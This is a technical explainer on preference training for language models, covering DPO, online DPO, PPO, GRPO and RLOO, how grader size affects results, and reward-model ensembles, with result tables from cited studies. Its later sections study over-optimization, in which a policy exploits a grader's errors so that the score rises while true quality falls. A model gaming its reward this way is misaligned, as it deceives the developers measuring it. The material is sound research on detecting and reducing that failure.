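In best-of-n sampling, the user gets the highest-scoring of n responses, and the policy's weights don't change. Cui and colleagues sampled up to 16 responses to each AlpacaEval prompt from UltraLM-13B, an open chat model, and scored them with UltraRM, which predicted about 71% of human choices correctly. GPT-4 then compared the highest-scoring response with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Cui and colleagues report a win rate of 76.5% with one sample, 84.6% with two and 91.5% with sixteen, so the second sample raised the win rate more than the next fourteen combined.

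GPT-4 judged this test and had also rated UltraRM's training data, so the test favors UltraRM. Ivison and colleagues also sampled 16 responses and used a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback to choose among them, which raised their starting model's average on a broader set of tests by 5.8 points.

Best-of-n can only choose among responses the policy already produces. Keeping the best of 16 samples makes a response at most 16 times as likely as before, which is a small change compared with what training can do.

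Rejection sampling makes the improvement permanent by fine-tuning the policy on A, with the loss $-\log\pi_\theta(A\mid x)$. Responses B to E have no effect on the update, so the policy doesn't learn what to avoid.

### Labeling pairs for DPO

Pair labeling uses a bad response as well as a good one. The developer marks A as chosen and E as rejected. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, did this with the UltraFeedback prompts, sampling five responses to each from the chat model they were about to train. Their grader was PairRM, a 400-million-parameter model that compares responses two at a time. DPO on these pairs raised Llama 3 8B Instruct from 26.0% to 40.3% on AlpacaEval 2, where the opponent is GPT-4 Turbo. (This win rate and the later ones from AlpacaEval 2 are corrected for response length.)

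Developers still use this recipe, with some filters. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese language model, describes sampling four responses per prompt and scoring them with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The developers kept a helpfulness pair only if the best score was above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the worst. They also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the policy wouldn't simply learn to write longer or shorter responses.

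The DPO loss comes from the penalized objective for policy training. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximizes this objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is impractical. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

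The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the reward of one response from that of another. *Direct Preference Optimization* therefore replaces the reward with an *implicit reward*, which measures how much more likely the response has become since training began:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The DPO loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with these implicit rewards:

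$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_c)-\hat r(x,y_r)\big)$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of A by 5 and lowered that of E by 15, A's implicit reward is 2 higher than E's and the loss is 0.13.

The DPO loss depends only on how much the log-probability of the chosen response, A, has changed since training began, compared with the change for the rejected response, E. The loss can therefore fall even when A becomes less likely, provided E's probability falls by a larger factor. It can also fall while A remains less likely than E. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

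### What a wrong label does

The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_r-\hat r_c)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big]$$

Each step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. If the grader had mistakenly scored E highest and A lowest, the first update would be equally large but in the opposite direction. The policy would become more likely to tell people to see a doctor and less likely to answer their question.

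Later in training, a wrong label has more influence than a correct one, as it does when fitting a reward model. Once answers like A have an implicit lead of 2, a correctly labeled pair has a weight of $\sigma(-2)=0.12$, and a reversed one $\sigma(2)=0.88$. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports that removing the weight can make the model's text degenerate, so developers can't just drop the weight to avoid the problem.

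Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses makes a wrong label less likely. If the scores fit the Bradley-Terry model, a labeler would prefer A to E 92% of the time, but B to C only 57% of the time. Sampling more responses might therefore give better pairs, because the highest and lowest scores would tend to be further apart.

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested pairing the highest-scoring sample with the lowest-scoring one on UltraFeedback prompts, using between 5 and 200 samples per prompt. This worked well with five samples, but results did not steadily improve with more, and for Llama 3 8B Instruct they got clearly worse.

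With 200 sampled responses per prompt, training worked best when the chosen response scored about two standard deviations above the prompt's average and the rejected one about two below. Llama 3 8B Instruct trained on these pairs scored 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about three points more than when trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The rejected response seems to cause the difference. Pairs with the lowest-scoring response had the lowest training loss, which suggests that they were too easy. The worst of 200 responses may be a failure that the policy hardly ever produces, so it teaches the policy little about its usual mistakes.

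Results were worse when the chosen and rejected responses had similar rewards. The score was only 34.6% when the rejected response's reward was one standard deviation above the average and the chosen response's was two above. Xiao and colleagues recommend choosing the response with the highest reward among all the samples and rejecting the one with the lowest reward among five random samples. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for two standard deviations below the average, although with normally distributed rewards it would be only about 1.2 below on average.

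Once a reward model has scored five responses to a prompt, those scores rank all ten possible pairs, so trying a different pair takes almost no extra compute. Each comparison by a human labeler costs money, so *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) proposes generating many responses and paying for labels only on the most informative pairs. Its rule for choosing pairs comes from a bound on how far the DPO-trained policy falls short of the best possible one. In tests on film reviews and HH-RLHF, the rule needed fewer labels than common ways of choosing pairs.

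### Repeating the cycle with fresh samples

After DPO changes the policy, the five responses may no longer resemble its current output. Its new responses may have stopped including advice to ask a doctor and started including too many warnings, and training on the old pair can't correct that. *Online DPO* samples new responses from the current policy, scores them, forms new pairs and updates the policy again.

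In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on questions that users had asked ChatGPT, with an 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model as the grader. A copy of the policy generated the responses, and they varied how often they updated this copy. For DPO, they paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. They also ran GRPO, a policy gradient method, on the raw scores. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions.

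| Training | Copy updated | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.3 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.2 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 steps | 81.6 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 5 steps | 78.7 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | Every step | 83.1 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | Every step | 75.2 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

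The offline run's responses all came from the starting version of the model being trained. Fresh samples added more than 20 points on AlpacaEval 2, where updating the copy that generated them every ten steps worked about as well as updating it at every step. The size of the gains differs a lot between the two judges, so 83.1% probably overstates how good the policy became. Fresh samples also helped on math problems, where a program checked the answers, so their advantage doesn't come only from the reward model. Offline DPO scored 53.7% on Math500, while the online and semi-online runs scored between 57% and 59%.

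Sampling responses during training is slow. In *Humanline* (2025), which used UltraFeedback prompts and an 8-billion-parameter grader, online GRPO took more than 12 times as long as an offline version. A modified offline method performed as well as online GRPO and trained over six times faster, so developers may not always need fully online training.

### When on-policy pairs help

A developer training on UltraFeedback prompts can use the dataset's own responses or sample new ones from the policy. The two are hard to compare fairly because GPT-4 labeled the original pairs and a different grader usually labels the new ones. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) removed this difference in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* by using PairRM both to relabel the binarized UltraFeedback pairs and to label pairs of responses from the policy. They trained three models with DPO for one or two rounds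 and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| First round | Second round | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B (before DPO) | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| UltraFeedback | None | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | None | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| UltraFeedback | On-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy | UltraFeedback | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
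| On-policy | On-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama did better with on-policy pairs in every round. Zephyr did best when trained first on UltraFeedback and then on its own responses. Phi-2 barely improved with either, and most of the differences in its column are small enough to be noise.

Sun, Li and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. A weak policy rarely produces a good response, so it first needs varied examples from other models. Once it writes reasonably well, it learns more from high-quality responses. They tested this by training Zephyr on pairs of responses from Llama 3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, Zephyr reached only 13.5% with these pairs, about the same as with its own responses. After a first round on UltraFeedback, it reached 29.3% with the Llama 3 pairs, compared with 23.8% with more UltraFeedback data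 and 33.3% with its own responses. Variety therefore seems to matter more at first and quality more later, though the policy's own responses had a further advantage in the second round.

The team also proposes a simple test for choosing between on-policy pairs and UltraFeedback's pairs. The developer samples responses from the policy and has the grader compare them with UltraFeedback's responses to the same prompts. If the policy's responses win more than half of the comparisons, the developer should use on-policy pairs. Llama's responses won 62%, Phi-2's won 23%, and Zephyr's won 40% before a round of training on UltraFeedback and 66% after it. The test takes about 3% as much computation as one pass of DPO training. It was wrong once for these three models. After a first round of training on its own responses, Zephyr won 58% of the comparisons, but UltraFeedback's pairs still helped it more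 than on-policy pairs did.

The experiment may understate the value of on-policy pairs, because the team sampled only two responses per prompt. Two responses from one policy are often similar, and the best and worst of five would have differed more. The test still makes sense for UltraFeedback, because its responses date from 2023 and Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from 2024, wrote better ones, as judged by PairRM. A developer starting from a recent chat model should usually sample new responses, while one starting from a weak or barely tuned model can use the original pairs first.

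### Policy gradient

Policy gradient methods use all five responses. They subtract the average score, 0.8, from each response's score, which leaves A with +1.2, B with +0.4, C with +0.1, D with −0.4 and E with −1.3. Each of these numbers, called an *advantage*, is the weight on the gradient of that response's log-probability. The update therefore makes A much more likely, hardly changes C's probability and makes E much less likely.

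Without subtracting the average score, this update would increase the probability of all four responses with positive scores, including D. The subtraction also removes the arbitrary constant in a Bradley-Terry model's scores.

The KL penalty enters through the reward. The gradient of the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

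where $b$ is the average, or *baseline*. At the first step the penalty is zero. Suppose the policy later samples the same five responses, after their log-probabilities have changed as in the table, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

| Response | Score | First advantage | Change in log-probability | Penalized reward | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | +1.2 | +5 | 1.5 | +0.7 |
| B | 1.2 | +0.4 | +2 | 1.0 | +0.2 |
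| C | 0.9 | +0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | +0.1 |
| D | 0.4 | −0.4 | −2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| E | −0.5 | −1.3 | −5 | 0.0 | −0.8 |

The updates are now smaller because the penalty has risen for A and fallen for E. They would stop once all five penalized rewards were equal, as they are under the optimal policy used to derive the DPO loss.

The methods differ mainly in the baseline. GRPO uses the group's average score, as in this example. RLOO compares each response with the average of the others, so A's first advantage would be 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5. PPO usually samples one response per prompt and gets its baseline from its extra network. It also treats each token as a separate action and limits how much one update can change a token's probability.

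*Back to Basics* argues that fine-tuning a language model doesn't need most of PPO's components. PPO's limit on updates took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it did no harm. With four samples per prompt, RLOO won 77.9% of comparisons on a summarization task, while PPO won 67.6%. The gap was much larger with a Llama model on Anthropic's dialogue data (64.1% for RLOO and 32.0% for PPO), but PPO's answers averaged only 16 tokens, so the PPO run may have been badly tuned.

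The same experiments compared RLOO with RAFT, a version of rejection sampling. With the same number of samples, RLOO had a higher win rate on every dataset. It was also less affected by random noise that the researchers added to the scores. To see why, suppose the grader overrates C, the long list among the five responses, and gives it 2.1 instead of 0.9. RAFT then trains only on C. In a policy gradient update, C has an advantage of 1.06, but A still has 0.96 and E has −1.54, so most of the update remains correct.

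### Results with PPO on UltraFeedback

Cui and colleagues used UltraRM to train UltraLM-13B with PPO on UltraFeedback's prompts. The run had 80 rounds of 512 responses each, about 41,000 in total. GPT-4 judged the policy before and after training.

| Test (opponent) | Before PPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (text-davinci-003) | 80.7 | 86.3 |
| Evol-Instruct (GPT-3.5) | 39.9 | 57.8 |
| UltraChat (GPT-3.5) | 38.2 | 64.9 |
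| Average win rate | 52.9 | 69.7 |

On AlpacaEval, the trained policy scored lower than best-of-16 sampling from the untrained policy, which scored 91.5%, although the team used different sampling settings for the two tests. But the trained policy needs to generate only one response per question, instead of 16.

PPO changed how the policy answered much more than it changed its knowledge. The policy's average score on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning rose only from 63.3 to 64.3. People also judged 266 of the comparisons and gave the team's model an average win rate of 64.3%, close to the 67.3% GPT-4 gave it. Their win rate for the model was much lower than GPT-4's on UltraChat (46.3% against 61.0%) but higher on Evol-Instruct (68.1% against 57.1%).

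Ivison and colleagues compared PPO with DPO on five datasets, including UltraFeedback. They trained PPO's reward model on the same preference pairs as the DPO policy and ran PPO on prompts from the same dataset.

| Category | Starting model | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 55.4 | 55.3 | 56.0 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 50.9 | 52.0 |
| Coding | 45.1 | 45.9 | 47.7 |
| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 69.3 | 71.5 |
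| Safety | 91.8 | 91.9 | 91.8 |
| Instruction-following | 44.2 | 52.8 | 54.4 |
| Average | 56.8 | 61.0 | 62.2 |

DPO achieved most of the gain without a reward model or any sampling. PPO added another 1.2 points, with gains in nearly every category. Across all five datasets, PPO's clearest advantages were in coding and safety, but it averaged 2.5 points lower than DPO on truthfulness, so its truthfulness lead on UltraFeedback may be specific to that dataset. The PPO policies were more likely to work through math problems step by step, which may explain their better reasoning scores.

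The comparison varies both the algorithm and the training data, since PPO learned from the policy's own responses and DPO learned from those of other models. When Lanchantin and colleagues also trained DPO on fresh samples from the policy, it did about as well as GRPO. PPO's advantage over DPO on UltraFeedback may therefore come largely from the fresh samples rather than the policy gradient.

### Order, size and the number of grader calls

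If the reward model had given A a score of 5.0 instead of 2.0, A would still be first and E last, so best-of-n, fine-tuning on the best response and DPO would be unaffected. In a policy gradient update, however, the average score would rise to 1.4. A's advantage would triple to 3.6, while B's would fall from +0.4 to −0.2, so the update would make a decent answer less likely. The original version of GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the scores. This cancels the effect of multiplying every score by the same number, but B's advantage would still be negative. In both policy gradient methods, the reward produces no update if all five scores are equal.

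| Use | What matters in the scores | When the grader runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Which is highest | n times for every answer to a user |
| Fine-tuning on the best response | Which is highest | n times per prompt in each round |
| Offline DPO | Which are highest and lowest | n times per prompt, before training |
| Online DPO | Which are highest and lowest | n times per prompt, throughout training |
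| Policy gradient | The size of every score | Once per sampled response, throughout training |

A filter that requires a minimum score gap, like the one for LLM-jp-4, makes the size of the scores matter for DPO too, but only in deciding which pairs to keep.

Training with a policy gradient can take fewer grader calls than labeling pairs. Scoring five responses to each of UltraFeedback's roughly 61,000 binarized prompts takes about 306,000 calls, while the PPO run with UltraRM took about 41,000. Best-of-16 reaches 41,000 calls after about 2,560 answers and needs 16 more for each new one. Offline labeling still has practical advantages, because the developer can finish it before training, reuse the pairs in several runs and avoid keeping the grader and the policy in memory together. In online training, each update waits for the grader's scores, so a slow grader slows training.

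## How the grader's size affects the model it trains

Ivison and colleagues tested the effect of grader size most directly. They fitted reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters to the same 60,908 UltraFeedback pairs, then used each as the grader in PPO to train the same 13-billion-parameter policy, Tulu 2, on UltraFeedback's prompts. They repeated the experiment with graders fitted to a mixture of six datasets.

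| Grader | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 | Policy average after PPO | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 62.2 | 53.0 | 26.1 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 62.8 | 58.0 | 26.7 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 7.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 | 25.7 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 9.5 | 61.8 | 51.5 | 31.6 |

With UltraFeedback data, the larger grader scored 12.6 points higher on RewardBench than the smaller one and nearly doubled the gain from best-of-16 sampling. But the policy it trained averaged only 0.6 points higher. About 0.4 of that came from a five-point difference on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math on which the untrained policy scored 46.0. GSM8K makes up half of one of the six categories in the average. Truthfulness and instruction-following scores were each about a point higher, while factual knowledge and coding scores were about half a point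 lower.

Even the math gain is uncertain. All the GSM8K scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests that the test used 200 questions. A five-point gain would then be ten questions, about the size of the random error in such a comparison. The larger grader also led to higher GSM8K scores in best-of-16 sampling, by a similar margin (67.0 against 60.5), so the gain is probably real, but its size is a rough estimate.

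### Why better selection led to little better training

In best-of-16 sampling, the grader rates answers to the test questions. In PPO it rates only answers to the training prompts, and the policy answers the test questions without it. Much of the grader's ability to judge answers can therefore fail to carry over to the policy. On Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, best-of-16 sampling scored 59.9 with the 70-billion-parameter grader and 50.0 with the smaller one. The category averages imply that after PPO the two policies scored about 50 and 51, so the larger grader's advantage had disappeared.

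Part of the difference in coding may come from how the programs were tested. For best-of-16, the team ran only the program the grader picked. The trained policies had ten attempts at each problem and passed if any attempt worked. A policy that had learned to write correct programs more reliably might gain little on a test this lenient.

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern with newer models. They fitted reward models with 9 and 32 billion parameters to the same data and used them to train a 9-billion-parameter policy. The larger grader helped modestly, and the gains from PPO were much smaller than those from best-of-n on math, science and coding. They also trained policies of different sizes with the same reward model, and the larger policies gained less.

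Ivison and colleagues also used different KL penalty coefficients in the two UltraFeedback runs, 0.05 with the 13-billion-parameter grader and 0.0325 with the larger one, because each grader worked best at a different setting. When they lowered the penalty further, the policy trained by the smaller grader became much worse overall, while the one trained by the larger grader held up better. A larger grader therefore seems to allow stronger optimization. Comparing the graders at their best settings mostly hides this difference.

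### Math prompts, mixed data and a newer policy

The larger grader was more useful when the team chose prompts to match the test. They ran PPO on GSM8K's training questions, on math questions from a wider range of sources, and on 20,000 random UltraFeedback prompts. Both 70-billion-parameter graders produced large gains with GSM8K's training questions, and the best policy's score rose from 46% to 62%. The 13-billion-parameter UltraFeedback grader produced worse policies with either set of math questions than with UltraFeedback's prompts, probably because its training data included too little math for it to grade the answers well.

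The 70-billion-parameter UltraFeedback grader also had trouble with the more varied math questions, so size only partly made up for unfamiliar prompts. Adding math and coding prompts to a general run with the larger grader slightly lowered the policy's average, from 62.8 to 62.4.

The mixture contained about 260,000 pairs, over four times as many as UltraFeedback alone. Both graders trained on it produced policies with lower average scores than the small UltraFeedback grader did. The 70-billion-parameter grader scored almost six points lower on RewardBench than the 13-billion-parameter one, and the gap was largest in the reasoning category, which is mostly code. Ivison and colleagues suspect the cause is noisy pairs from StackExchange, which a larger model has more capacity to fit. The policy trained with the 70-billion-parameter grader had the best AlpacaEval 2 score of the four, so a developer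 who tested only on AlpacaEval would have chosen that grader despite its policy's lower average.

The team repeated the UltraFeedback comparison with a policy built on Llama 3 8B, which averaged 61.3 before preference training. PPO with an 8-billion-parameter grader raised this to 64.9, and PPO with the 70-billion-parameter grader raised it to 65.8. The larger grader added 3.8 points in reasoning and 3.2 in truthfulness but lost about a point each in factual knowledge and coding. DPO on the same pairs, without a grader, reached 64.1.

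Each result comes from a single run, so differences of half a point may be partly luck. PPO can also fail. When the team trained the Llama policy with the 70-billion-parameter grader on the prompts with added math and code, the policy's average dropped to 58.9 and its reasoning score to 40.6.

### Labels from a 0.4B and an 8B grader

The choice of grader made more difference when one of the graders was very small. Meng and colleagues first trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on labels from PairRM, the very small grader, then repeated the training with labels from ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows the results for DPO and for SimPO, their variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

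| Training | Grader | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 26.0 | 22.3 | 68.7 |
| DPO | PairRM, 0.4B | 40.3 | 32.6 | 49.8 |
| DPO | ArmoRM, 8B | 48.2 | 35.2 | 54.5 |
| SimPO | PairRM, 0.4B | 44.7 | 33.8 | 50.7 |
| SimPO | ArmoRM, 8B | 53.7 | 36.5 | 55.7 |

Meng and colleagues tested nine training methods, and all of them did better on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard with ArmoRM's labels. DPO's win rate rose by 7.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.6 on Arena-Hard. The DPO results show the grader's effect more clearly than the SimPO results, because Meng and colleagues changed SimPO's settings along with the grader.

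The graders differ in more than size. PairRM is a small encoder from an older generation of language models, and it compares two responses at a time. ArmoRM started from Llama 3 8B and scores each response separately, predicting ratings for several aspects of the response and combining them into one score. The two were also trained on different data. The 7.9-point gain therefore comes from using a better grader, and nobody has measured how much of it is due to the extra parameters. A large gain in this size range is consistent with the ranking results, where size mattered much more below 8 billion parameters than above.

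All four trained policies lost at least 13 points on GSM8K. A better grader made the drop smaller, but the training settings seem to matter more. When Meng and colleagues halved SimPO's learning rate, the policy stayed within two points of its original score on a version of GSM8K without worked examples, but its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 53.7 to 44.6. Gemma 2 9B, trained on ArmoRM's labels, improved on AlpacaEval 2 without losing any math ability.

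### Over-optimization

Ivison and colleagues also trained their best policy for three passes through the prompts instead of one. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 as its judge, kept rising, but its scores on other tests got worse. IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as a minimum word count, peaked halfway through the first pass, and GSM8K peaked at the end of that pass.

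*Over-optimization* is the stage of training at which the grader's score still rises while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when it begins. Human judgments would have cost too much for so many measurements, so they used the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward, in place of true quality. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model and fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to the labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small model and checked the results with the gold reward.

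One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, a 12-million-parameter grader picked "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. With 100 samples, it picked a response about a tornado, which it scored much higher than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but which had a gold reward of −0.34. A larger set of samples was more likely to include a bad response that the grader overrated. Results for a single prompt are erratic, and with 30,000 samples the gold reward was back up to 0.55, but the curve of gold reward against number of samples is smooth when averaged over many prompts.

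Gao and colleagues describe the curve with $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold reward, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each reward model. The constant $a$ determines how quickly quality improves at first, and $b$ determines how strongly it later declines. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at $d=a/2b$ with a value of $a^2/4b$. For reinforcement learning, it peaks where $\log d=a/b-1$. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

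The KL divergence of best-of-n is at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for 16 samples. The next table applies the formula with $a=1$ and two invented values of $b$.

| Samples | KL divergence | Gold reward, b = 0.3 | Gold reward, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.80 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.66 | 1.84 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.16 | 2.16 |

With four samples, the two graders are almost equally useful. With the worse grader, quality peaks at about 40 samples and then falls, while with the better one it is still rising at 60,000.

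As reward models grew, $b$ fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, $a$ was about the same for every size. A larger grader therefore made little difference early in training, but it delayed the peak and made it higher. This may partly explain why Ivison and colleagues found such a small difference after a single pass with a KL penalty, and a larger one when they weakened the penalty.

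### What causes the decline

Random error in the grader isn't enough to explain why quality falls. Suppose the grader's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point above average in true quality. Selecting for higher scores therefore still raises true quality, but by half as much as it raises the score.

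Quality falls only if the grader is systematically wrong about the responses that optimization favors. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the policy moves away from the grader's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, a reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. They interpret the fall in $b$ as a sign that larger reward models are more robust to such shifts.

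More preference data also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing. A single pass through 8,000 different comparisons helped, but four passes through the same 2,000 didn't. Binarized UltraFeedback has about 30 times as many pairs as this 2,000-comparison threshold, although its GPT-4 labels are noisy and Gao and colleagues' labels were not.

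*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) suggests that the benefit of more data grows slowly. Its formula makes the gain in quality proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

where $M$ is the amount of preference data and $K$ the amount of optimization. When data is the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases the gain by only about 41%. The dependence on $M$ fitted well for reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, in tests that used simulated preferences and didn't train a policy.

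In Gao and colleagues' runs, a KL penalty didn't increase the gold reward the policy earned at a given KL divergence from its starting point. The penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Their 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

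DPO can over-optimize too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and related methods, measuring quality by win rates as judged by GPT-4. The formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting the loss for response length didn't prevent the decline in win rates.

Gao and colleagues used the same gold reward model to label the training data and to measure the final results, so their experiment covers only the error that arises when a grader fails to learn its labels. A larger reward model trained on UltraFeedback can learn GPT-4's preferences more accurately, but that doesn't make those preferences any closer to people's.

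### Several graders instead of one

Developers can also combine several reward models, in the hope that a bad response won't get a high score from all of them. Suppose three graders give an ordinary good response 1.0 each, and give a strange one 3.0, 0.4 and 0.5. The strange response has the higher average (1.3), so a policy trained on the average will move towards it. But its lowest score is 0.4, so a policy trained on the lowest score will move towards the good response instead.

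*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested three ways to combine scores from several reward models: taking the average, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. An ensemble almost always did better than a single reward model. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the lowest score and the disagreement penalty eliminated over-optimization, but averaging still led to over-optimization when 25% of the labels were wrong. In PPO, the lowest score and the disagreement penalty reduced over-optimization but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. The results held for larger reward models and more data.

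Running several complete reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes an ensemble that needs less, a single 1.3-billion-parameter model with three output heads. In PPO it reached about the same gold reward as three separate models, and both did better than a single ordinary reward model.

Later work gives less reason for optimism about ensembles, because their members tend to make the same mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members' errors cancel out on average, the policy approaches the best possible one as the ensemble grows. The shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ members, so quadrupling the ensemble would halve it. But adding members doesn't remove a flaw they all share.

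*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that ensembles in earlier experiments were more robust when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they shared a pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning. Even the more varied ensembles had some failures in common.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which four language models from different developers judged whether a math solution was correct, and the average of their judgments was the reward. The policy's accuracy on GSM8K improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising, as had happened with a single judge. The judges were general language models rather than fitted reward models, and averaging is the least cautious way to combine judgments.

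Reward models trained on UltraFeedback all learn from GPT-4's ratings, so the members of an ensemble will tend to agree wherever GPT-4 rates worse responses higher.

### Generative judges from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters

A newer experiment varies the grader's size more widely. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used online DPO to train policies to write short stories. Their graders were *generative judges*, language models that write their verdict as text. The policies and judges all came from Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

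The gold reward was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on pairs of Reddit stories, where the story with more votes was marked as better. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. This gold judge then labeled about 22,000 other pairs to train smaller judges. At each size, one version answered directly and another wrote out its reasoning first. During policy training, a judge compared each pair of new stories in both orders, and the researchers dropped the pair if the two verdicts canceled out.

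The researchers rated the policies on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons, and averaged the five highest gold ratings from each run. Policies with 4 billion parameters reached ratings of 1467, 1513 and 1630 when trained by direct-answer judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, respectively. The policy trained by the largest judge would therefore beat the one trained by the 4-billion-parameter judge about 72% of the time, so a grader can usefully be more than three times as large as the policy. The trend was less regular for judges that reasoned first, and the policy trained by the 8-billion-parameter judge (1488) did slightly better than the one trained by the 14-billion-parameter judge (1437).

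With judges that answered directly, extra parameters were at least as useful in the policy as in the judge. An 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter judge scored 1645, compared with 1513 for a 4-billion-parameter policy with an 8-billion-parameter judge. When the judges reasoned before answering, the smaller policy with the larger judge did better.

At every size, the judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often on the test pairs, but they usually trained worse policies. The table shows how much higher the policy's peak rating was with the direct-answer judge.

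| Policy | Judge | Lead with the direct-answer judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
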